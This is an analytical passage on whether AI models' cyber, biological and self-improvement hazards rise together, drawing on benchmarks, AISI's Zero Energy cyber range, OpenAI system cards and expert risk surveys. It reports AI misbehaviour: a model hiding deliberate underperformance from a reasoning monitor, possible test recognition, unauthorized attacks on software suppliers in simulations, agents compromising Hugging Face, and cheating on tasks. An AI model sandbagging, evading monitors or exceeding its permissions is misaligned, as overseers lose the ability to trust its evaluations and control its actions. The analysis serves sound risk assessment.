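One pair of tests in his data, coding and difficult general knowledge, had a correlation of only 0.04. This pair may matter more for hazards than the average correlation does, because cyber skill draws heavily on coding and biological skill on knowledge. But the correlation may be low partly because of when the models were tested. If most models that took the harder knowledge test were already close to the maximum on the coding test, their coding scores would hardly vary, which would weaken any correlation.

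### Tests of dangerous skills

None of these analyses directly tests whether skills in the three hazard domains rise together, which would require giving cyber, biology and autonomy tests to the same models over many releases. Epoch AI found almost no cybersecurity tests in its general pool and had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index. Epoch scales that index to grow at the same overall pace as the general one, so the two rising together on a chart is not evidence that the skills are linked.

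Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares the same models across several hazards, but it measures safeguards and behaviour. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. Gemini's safeguards were weaker in both cases, as one would expect if a developer's safeguards share weaknesses, but these rates don't measure how much either model knows.

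Progress is best documented in cybersecurity. AISI estimates a model's time horizon for cyber tasks, defined as the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every eight months, then revised the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the horizon would grow almost threefold at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a new trend.

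An independent estimate supports the idea of a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness. Epoch could not tell whether gains in finding unknown weaknesses came from better models or from a sharp rise in spending on the search. Two skills that an attacker needs may therefore advance at different rates, even within one hazard domain.

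Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network test. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for its corporate, management and research accounts. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and did not plant any route for an attacker to find. Each model started on a machine with network access but no passwords, and was told only to take control of the research systems.

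GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the other run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI cautioned that it might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes show that it can do the task, but they would not be surprising even if its true success rate were only 80%. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to pass.

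A mistake in the setup of the test network's router let the models pretend that their connections came from inside the company, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models started "from a position of assumed compromise". The results are therefore good evidence about what the models can do once inside a network, but much weaker evidence about whether they could get in. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error does not explain the difference between the models. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network.

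GPT-6 Astra's change from no successes to complete success does not necessarily mean that it gained a completely new ability. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber skills, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The gains were large but partial, with success rising from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

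Long tasks can exaggerate a gain because an error at any step may ruin the whole attempt. Suppose an attack needs 20 successful steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 85% of the time completes the attack in about 4% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time completes it in 54%. A moderate improvement in a general skill, such as noticing and repairing mistakes, could therefore look like a sudden leap in every domain where the work takes many steps at a computer.

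The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees cyber skill emerging as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. This supports the idea of a shared driver, but AISI's estimates of the speed of progress depend on how it runs its tests. Its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, so that limit would have stopped it after about 3% of those tokens.

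Biology has no comparable series. The best evidence about physical work is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They assigned 153 novices to use AI models or rely on the internet while attempting laboratory tasks that resembled the steps for producing a virus. Only 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6% of the internet group (about five) completed the core sequence, though the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the help might have made no difference or even reduced success.

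The trial took place in mid-2025, more than a year before the models that solved Zero Energy came out. It also tested people using a model, whereas Zero Energy tested models working alone. If the cyber results look much more alarming than the biological ones, the cause may be the domain, the date or the kind of test. These results are not enough to calculate whether cyber and biological skills improved in the same releases.

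### Correlated scores and correlated harm

Even if scores in every domain rose together exactly, the chances of harm might not. In the common-driver example, the driver raised the chance of each catastrophe from 2% to 42%. Suppose instead that materials and laboratory work limit biological attacks so much that the same driver raises the chance of a biological catastrophe only from 8% to 18%. Each hazard still has a marginal probability of 10%, and the same advance in skill still raises both. But the correlation between the two catastrophes falls from 0.28 to 0.07, and the chance of a biological catastrophe given a cyber one falls from 36% to about 16%.

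The obstacles outside the model differ greatly between domains. A cyber attacker needs a computer and a target, and many criminals already make money from cyber attacks. A biological attacker also needs materials and a laboratory, and few people want to cause mass death. Defenders work at different speeds too. After Zero Energy, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, whereas developing a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months at best.

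An autonomy hazard may not need an attacker, since the danger can come from the model's own behaviour, which the model's skill predicts poorly. AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra, the more skilled successor to GPT-6 Astra, cheated in only 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks, compared with 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

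A sceptic could go further and argue that general skill rarely decides whether an attack succeeds. In cybersecurity, many weaknesses come from how a particular organisation has set up its systems. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the security firm XBOW found access to a running system often more useful to Mythos Preview than access to the source code. The model was excellent at finding weaknesses but mediocre at some tasks that required judgement. A real attacker would also have to get into the network and avoid the people watching it, which Zero Energy did not test. In biology, most of the novices in the trial failed at the laboratory bench, even though they had models that did well on written tests.

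A skill can raise the total risk without being decisive in every attack, as long as it was the only thing some attackers lacked. In Zero Energy, the two Astra models worked out their own methods by testing hypotheses and building tools, which replaced expertise that an attacker would otherwise have had to hire. General skill can also get around other obstacles. In October 2026, AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, because a company's restrictions on who may use such a tool are less effective if an agent can recreate it.

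Low costs strengthen this reply in cybersecurity. At $168 per attempt, an attacker could try 100 companies for less than $17,000. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success (an invented figure), the attacker would have about a 95% chance of getting into at least one. A biological attacker cannot repeat attempts as easily, because each failure uses up materials and weeks of work and may attract attention. This difference would shrink if laboratories let models operate equipment directly, as in OpenAI's description of the Critical threshold for biology.

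## Which thresholds were crossed in which releases

Developers have to decide when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, because benchmark scores don't settle the question. OpenAI's decisions can be put in date order because the company publishes a system card, a report on its safety tests, with each major model. Each card includes the company's decision for each of its three tracked categories.

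OpenAI's four threshold crossings came in four different releases over 16 months. If shared skills make several hazards possible at once, some releases should cross thresholds in more than one category, though none of OpenAI's has yet. But a new model usually keeps its predecessor's abilities, so GPT-6.2 Astra now meets a threshold in all three categories.

### Four crossings in 16 months

Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of its reasoning model o3 to reach the High threshold in biology. A month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could operate websites and programs for a user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry.

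GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first High model in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the first general-purpose model with the matching safeguards followed in March. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, and treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below High in AI self-improvement.

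In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*). *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, reports that further tests convinced the company that the model had reached it. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. In both biology and cybersecurity, the public had roughly four weeks' notice before the model's release.

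OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, reports the most recent crossing, in which GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in AI self-improvement. The card also covers a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, which did not reach High in that category.

| Release | Model | Category | Threshold first reached | Time since the previous crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | High | – |
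| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | High | About 7 months |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical | About 7 months |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | AI self-improvement | High | About 11 weeks |

This record seems to be evidence against the idea that hazards arrive together, but it is too short to be strong evidence. For illustration, if OpenAI had made ten releases in the period, and each of the four thresholds was equally likely to be crossed in any of them, independently of the others, all four would be crossed in different releases about half the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50%). Four separate crossings are therefore unsurprising if the thresholds are unrelated, and not very surprising if they are loosely linked. They are good evidence only against the extreme case, in which one advance makes a model cross every threshold at once.

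Even when a developer crosses two thresholds months apart, every new release from the second crossing on carries both hazards. OpenAI first reached its High thresholds in two categories at different times, but it treated the GPT-5.6 models as High in both. Someone who defeated every safeguard on one of those models would have gained both sets of abilities.

### What the dates measure

OpenAI's verdicts on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex were precautionary, whereas it concluded that the two Astra models meet their thresholds. In biology, OpenAI was still treating GPT-6 Astra as High as a precaution in September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that studies of real laboratory work might change that conclusion. The randomized trial in mid-2025 that found no clear benefit to novices from AI help also leaves room for doubt. Models may have become useful to novices some time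 after July 2025, or may not be useful to them yet, so the real crossing in biology could be much closer to the others than the table suggests.

A developer can also have a capability before it releases a model with that capability. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it was deploying "externally" at High in self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached High earlier. Such a gap matters most for self-improvement, because a model can speed up AI research inside the company before any customer has access to it.

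Work on safeguards can also delay a release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, so the interval between the two cybersecurity crossings partly reflects how long that work took.

### Biology: how much depends on the scoring

To decide whether a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI looks for laboratory skills that a novice would lack, such as finding out why an experiment failed. It runs four tests and compares the model's results with experts' scores. For two of the tests in the table below, the bar is the score of an expert who does better than about 80% of colleagues. For the test of tacit knowledge, which people usually gain only by doing the work, the bar is the score experts get when the most common expert answer to each question counts as their joint answer.

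| GPT-6 Astra on three of the four tests for High | OpenAI's bar | Score as measured | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The last column adjusts for refusals, because models now refuse many dangerous questions. OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer, since the model might have known it, and so gets an upper limit on the model's ability. On tacit knowledge, this adjustment moves the model from well below the bar to well above it. OpenAI counted that test as passed and so found the model above the bar on three of the four tests. It warned that some scores had jumped mostly because safety training had made the model refuse more often, not because the model had learned more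 biology.

For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI relies mainly on design problems, such as predicting which versions of a virus's protein shell will still package its genetic material, or how well various coronavirus spike proteins will enter cells. GPT-6 Astra stayed below the bar on all four current tests. In GPT-6 Astra's card, OpenAI retired two of its three previous tests for this threshold and added three new ones. It was also considering retiring two of the four High tests, because models may be getting close to the best possible score.

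These changes may well be improvements, but they make the record harder to interpret. If OpenAI announces that a model has crossed the Critical threshold in biology, outsiders will have to ask whether the model improved or the new tests detected something the old ones had missed.

### What changed with GPT-6.2

The GPT-6.2 release is the best single case for checking whether skills in different categories rise at the same time, because the same company tested biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement only 11 weeks after the previous Astra. The card includes tests for both thresholds in biology, the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in self-improvement.

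Results on biology tests changed little. thezvi reads the card as showing a slight decline on the tests for High and small net progress on the tests for Critical. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found "mixed changes" and no distinct step up. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the virology troubleshooting questions, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. It did a little better on questions about human pathogens, and worse on molecular biology and highly specialized knowledge. On a test of evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA, a version without safeguards scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for its predecessor.

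A change of three points in either direction is small compared with the effect of the scoring rules. GPT-6 Astra's virology score is 56% if refusals count as failures, 63% if they count as successes, and about 58% in SecureBio's results, which exclude refused questions.

Not all outside testers agreed that biology was flat. According to thezvi, the firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's description of an exploratory Sequitur test in which the model had to carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work. It altered the DNA of three harmless organisms, operated the instruments, recovered from its own mistakes and interpreted the data, with no guidance after the start. If the improvement appeared on this test, it would fit the idea that the shared skill is the ability to finish long tasks, because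 the model would have become better at running a laboratory without knowing more biology. OpenAI has not yet decided what score on this test would be concerning.

Creativity was a weak point for the model. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to draw dangerous ideas out of it with short, open-ended requests. Turner quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. Refusals cannot explain this result, because the version they tested had no safeguards.

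Deliberate underperformance might explain some of GPT-6.2 Astra's test results. thezvi suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and did less well than it could have, whether or not this was a conscious choice. The evidence is indirect. OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor. In an earlier experiment, OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to hide this, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately answered wrong.

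The experiment shows that the model can hide deliberate underperformance when asked to, but it isn't evidence that the model does so unprompted. The small gain SecureBio measured on virology would also be odd if the model were trying to look weak. Still, an unchanged score is weaker evidence of unchanged ability than it was a year earlier.

GPT-6.2 Astra improved on some cybersecurity tests. Infobae reports that in an internal OpenAI test using recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages, the model ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The security firm Irregular watched the new model find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. But Irregular's overall results showed no improvement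 over GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi, and Irregular's 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

A model can meet the Critical threshold by finding unknown flaws and turning them into working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave two main examples from expert-led tests. GPT-6 Astra broke out of a hardened browser when the browser opened a web page, and it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. The model also scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because those flaws might have appeared in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones, and there too the model far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are strong evidence of skill, but whether they amount to "many" systems is a judgement, and a company that wanted to delay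 the verdict could have asked for more evidence.

OpenAI's framework has no cybersecurity level above Critical, so GPT-6.2 could not cross another cybersecurity threshold, however much it improved. The release improved on at least some measures in two categories, but the table shows a crossing in only one. With more levels, it might have shown crossings in both.

### Self-improvement, and why Sol fell short

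OpenAI's framework sets the High threshold for self-improvement at help equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI used five tests to judge whether GPT-6.2 had reached it. In the two it calls early-stage tests, the model does a contained task, either finding out from code and logs why an OpenAI experiment failed or writing a small program that runs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version. The other three are closer to research. In these, the model has to cut the time needed to train a small language model from scratch, improve an existing model within a fixed budget of time and computing power, or build a model that does well in a data-science competition.

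thezvi calls the result on NanoGPT, the training-time test, "a huge jump". He takes it as a sign of how quickly an AI system can go from being little help on a task to being very useful. But a moderate improvement at each step could produce such a jump, as in the earlier example of the 20-step attack. The threshold describes how much more useful the model is to OpenAI's researchers, and a jump on a single test is weak evidence of that.

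GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in self-improvement but GPT-6.2 Sol did not, though they have the same ratings in the other two categories (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). The two models are close in many other respects. On the browser test, Sol ran its own code in 50.5% of attempts, three points behind GPT-6.2 Astra and far ahead of the older GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one demanding coding benchmark at a fifth of the cost. The gap was also very small on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

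OpenAI designed Sol as an efficient model for everyday work and Astra for the hardest projects. Astra may have a higher self-improvement rating because long, open-ended research draws on an ability that coding tests barely measure and that Sol has less of. Or the two models may be nearly equal in self-improvement, with the threshold falling between them, in which case the difference in ratings would exaggerate the difference in danger. Sol has almost the same cyber skill as Astra and is cheaper, so it may be more useful to an attacker who can get past the safeguards.

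### How likely one release is to cross two thresholds

Apart from the details of any one card, the size of the step between releases affects how often crossings coincide. Suppose that two thresholds lie on a single scale of general capability, *d* points apart, and that each release is *s* points more capable than the one before. The only way for the thresholds to fall in different releases is for some release to land between them. If the thresholds could lie anywhere relative to the releases, this happens with probability *d*/*s*, as long as *d* is smaller than *s*. So:

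P(one release crosses both) = 1 − *d*/*s* if *d* is less than *s*, and 0 otherwise

If two thresholds are 2 points apart and each release raises capability by 5 points (both figures are invented), the chance that one release crosses both is 1 − 2/5, or 60%. If capability rises by 15 points a year, roughly the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a developer's models need about seven weeks to cover the gap. For a given gap, that time depends only on the pace of progress, but the public sees progress only at releases, so the two crossings appear either on the same day or in separate releases.

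| Illustration: thresholds 2 points apart, progress of 15 points a year | Time between releases | Chance that one release crosses both | Interval if they are separate | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 1 point | 3.5 weeks | 0% | 7 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Steps of 3 points | 10 weeks | 33% | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Steps of 5 points | 17 weeks | 60% | 17 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Steps of 10 points | 35 weeks | 80% | 35 weeks | 7 weeks |

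The average interval is the same in every row, so small, frequent releases make the interval more predictable but not longer on average. If defenders need four weeks to prepare for the second hazard, 1-point steps always give them enough time, while 5-point steps give them none in 60% of cases. If they need 12 weeks, 1-point steps never give them enough time, while 5-point steps do in 40% of cases. Defenders therefore can't rely on the release schedule to give them time for slow work such as stockpiling medical supplies, and need to start it early.

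If a developer holds back a finished model while it trains the next one, the eventual release is a larger step in capability and is more likely to cross several thresholds at once. In the example, waiting until a 5-point step has grown to 10 points raises that chance from 60% to 80%. Pausing training as well avoids this, because capability stops rising during the wait. OpenAI did some of both in the summer of 2026. It paused certain training for two weeks after its agents had compromised the AI company Hugging Face's systems, and it held back larger runs for longer, restarting one on 28 August.

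The more thresholds there are, the more likely it is that one release crosses several. If three thresholds lie at 0, 2 and 4 points and each release advances 5 points, one release crosses all three 20% of the time and exactly two of them the other 80%. Three different releases can never cross one each, because at most one release can land within a stretch of 4 points. OpenAI has at least two thresholds left to cross, Critical in biology and Critical in self-improvement, and nobody knows how far apart they are. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, the company has begun to prepare for the biology threshold by working out four representative scenarios.

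An assessor who doesn't know the gap between the two thresholds can average over the possibilities. If any gap from 0 to 10 points is equally likely and each release scores 5 points higher than the last, the chance that one release crosses both thresholds is 25%.

OpenAI's past releases are consistent with the calculation but don't test it, because the gaps between thresholds are estimated from the same release dates. At 15 points a year, the intervals between crossings would correspond to gaps of about 8, 9 and 3 points, and the step from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra would be about 3 points. The formula predicts separate crossings when the gaps are at least as wide as the steps, and the thresholds were crossed separately. An interval of one release is also compatible with many gaps. Critical in cybersecurity and High in self-improvement were crossed in consecutive Astra releases, so they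 could be almost next to each other or nearly two steps apart.

The assumption of a single scale is more doubtful than the arithmetic. GPT-6.2 Astra advanced much further in self-improvement than in biology, so crossing a threshold depends at least partly on factors specific to its category. If the true position of each threshold shifts with the training a developer funds, the gap *d* is not fixed. A company could widen it by holding back training in one category, or close it by accident.

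A hazard becomes possible when any company's model reaches the necessary level, so the relevant step for the world is between successive leading models, whoever makes them. SecureBio plots Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 alongside GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of its virology results, and thezvi reports that Epoch found GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about equal on general capability. If two equally capable developers alternated releases, each 5-point step would become two of 2.5 points, and the chance that one release crossed both thresholds in the example would fall from 60% to 20%.

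Threshold announcements from different companies are hard to combine because each company writes its own thresholds, chooses its own tests and decides how much doubt justifies a precaution. OpenAI's "High" level may not correspond to any level at Anthropic or Google. Two companies could announce crossings in the same week for models of quite different ability, or months apart for equally dangerous models.

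## Expert surveys and the problem of adding their answers

Companies' thresholds are hard to combine partly because they are not probabilities. Researchers have therefore asked experts how likely each kind of catastrophe is. Although the answers share one scale, adding them does not necessarily give the total risk, because separate probabilities do not determine the total, whether experts give them in a survey or an assessor invents them.

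### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries through emails to a list they had compiled, nominations by other participants, a public form and professional networks. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Of the 826 people invited by email or nomination, 163 completed the survey. In total, 214 experts finished all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

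For each of 24 risk domains, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. The catastrophic level meant more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or a comparable harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts divided the points separately for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new protections against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers averaged the experts' answers.

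| Average probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The order of the first two rows means little, because their 95% intervals overlap (16.9% to 26.4% and 15.1% to 27.5%). These intervals reflect the spread of opinion in the panel and don't account for the possibility that the whole panel is wrong in the same direction. Experts rated only the domains they claimed to know, so the number of raters per domain ranged from 34 to 163. Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

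### What the separate answers allow

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 domains at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. These chances add up to at least 180%, which cannot be a probability. The sum could be the expected number of catastrophes over that period, at least 1.8, but only if no catastrophe is counted in more than one domain.

If the 18 domains were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they overlapped completely, so that the other catastrophes happened only when the most likely one did, the chance could be as low as the largest single estimate, 21.5%. By the rules for combining marginal probabilities, the survey is consistent with anything from 21.5% to 100%. With pragmatic mitigations, the experts still gave every domain at least 5% and the highest ones 12%, so the chance of at least one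 catastrophe could be anything from 12% to 100%. Independence would give at least 71%.

The answers are even less informative about the chance of several catastrophes in the same five years. If each of the 18 domains had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of two or more could be anywhere from about 5% to 90%. If the domains were independent, it would be 55%.

Saeri and colleagues recognize the problem with adding the answers and warn in a footnote against concluding that the experts thought at least one catastrophe highly likely. The survey did not ask about the joint probability, and the outcomes are probably correlated. The paper does not estimate how strong the correlation is. Saeri and colleagues argue elsewhere that one AI system can enable cyberattacks, spread disinformation and speed up weapons development, which in effect describes a common cause.

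Simplified reports can hide the problem. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens by giving a one-in-five chance that AI will either acquire dangerous weapons skills or do harm on a scale that could kill millions of people. That sentence combines the two domains with the highest estimates, so one in five is right only if nearly every catastrophe in one domain is also a catastrophe in the other. If the two never coincided, the chance of at least one would be 42.5%. The sentence also omits that a loss of $100 billion would count as a catastrophe, even if nobody died.

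Some decisions don't need a total risk estimate. MIT's project web page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. By that standard, a single domain at that level is enough to justify action. A government deciding how many emergencies to prepare for at once has a harder problem, because 5% and 90% would call for very different plans.

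### One event under several headings

Suppose a future agent broke into computer systems on a much larger scale than OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and shut down essential infrastructure across a continent. This would count as catastrophic in the survey. One expert might enter it under dangerous capabilities, which covers cyber-offence and self-proliferation. Another might choose AI pursuing its own goals, the survey's closest match for loss of control. A third might call it a cyberattack. If the developer had rushed the agent's release to beat a rival, competitive dynamics would fit as well.

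Saeri and colleagues offer a rule for separating two of these domains. A harm belongs under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could also come about through an accident or the AI's own goals. But they concede that the two overlap in practice, and that an AI helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. They nevertheless write in their supplement that the classification's designers meant its domains to be mutually exclusive, and that the experts had to rate clearly distinct risks.

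An event can be counted twice even if no expert makes a mistake. A security specialist might rate only weapons and cyberattacks, while a researcher on AI goals might rate only AI pursuing its own goals. Both would be right to include a cyberattack by a rogue AI in their estimates. It is counted twice only when someone adds the two published averages.

Double counting and dependence both make the chance of at least one catastrophe smaller than the sum of the separate figures, so they are easy to confuse. In the illustration below, the two highest figures overlap by 15 percentage points, and the remaining parts never coincide.

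| Illustration: probabilities of 21.5% and 21% with an overlap of 15 points | One event entered twice | Two events with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one catastrophe | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Two catastrophes | 0% | 15% |
| Expected number | 0.275 | 0.425 |

An emergency planner needs to know which column is right. If the estimates count the same crisis twice, there is never more than one crisis to handle, and the separate estimates exaggerate the expected loss. If the hazards share a cause, two crises happen together in more than half of the cases where any crisis occurs.

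Some of the 24 headings are causes of catastrophe rather than kinds of catastrophe. Competitive dynamics is a race that leads companies to release unsafe systems, and governance failure is the absence of rules that would have stopped them. Either could lead to a cyberattack, a weapon or another harm on the list, so listing them beside those harms guarantees some double counting. Removing both would lower the sum for the 18 domains from at least 180% to at least 160%, and the figure that assumes independence from 85% to 81%. Much more of the overlap probably lies between headings that describe actual harms.

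Asking about each domain separately can also make the total too low. Suppose AI-assisted cyberattacks cost $60 billion over the five years and AI-assisted fraud cost another $60 billion. Neither loss would count as catastrophic alone, but the combined $120 billion would. An expert who thought this likely would be right to put few points on "catastrophic" in either domain, and no method of combining those answers could recover the missing risk.

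### Forecasters who also gave a total

A survey that asks for the total risk as well as the separate risks offers a check on adding the separate answers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked for both. It ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT, so its AI forecasts are dated, but the comparison is still useful. Williams, writing with the organisers, describes the participants as 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Hadshar, in another post written with the organisers, reports the superforecasters' median answers for each hazard and for the total.

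| Superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Pathogens, natural or engineered | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.004% |
| Sum of these four | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total risk, from a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

Overlap between the hazards can only make the total lower than the sum. Here the total is higher than the sum for catastrophe and about twice as high for extinction, so something other than dependence must explain most of the gap. The forecasters may have been thinking of dangers missing from the list. The organisers also asked about pathogens in a separate survey, because they worried about spreading dangerous information, and some participants did not answer it. Or the forecasters may not have compared their total with its parts.

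Using medians could also create such a gap. Suppose three forecasters each estimate the probabilities of three hazards that never occur together. Each forecaster gives 10% to a different hazard and 1% to the other two. Every forecaster's total is 12%, but the median for each hazard is 1%, so the medians add up to 3%. Researchers who want to compare a total with its parts should make the comparison for each person before summarizing the group.

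The experts' answers are even harder to compare. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the total risk by 2100 at 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction. Hadshar's figures for AI, 12% and 3%, come only from the AI specialists, and just seven biology specialists completed the later survey about pathogens. A difference between the total risk and the separate risks added together could therefore reflect who answered each question.

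Williams found another mismatch in the biology questions. The experts gave higher estimates of overall risk than the superforecasters, especially for engineered pathogens, but the two groups gave similar estimates for particular routes, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons. Perhaps some participants did not relate their overall estimates to their estimates for the routes. Or the experts may have been thinking of a route the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself. That event would be both an AI catastrophe and a biological one, so adding a tournament's estimates for the two would count it twice.

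Forecasts on the website Metaculus allow a rougher comparison over time. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that between summer 2022 and mid-2023, Metaculus users raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% and of any global catastrophe from 30% to 38%. If the AI danger were independent of the others and nothing else had changed, the total would have risen to about 37%. If most AI catastrophes happened only alongside other catastrophes, it would have risen much less. The users apparently treated AI as a largely separate danger, although their estimates of the other dangers may also have changed.

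Tournament participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This is a correlation between opinions, and a forecaster who is pessimistic about everything may still believe that the hazards are independent. But this correlation matters to anyone who has to rely on the forecasts without knowing whose are best.

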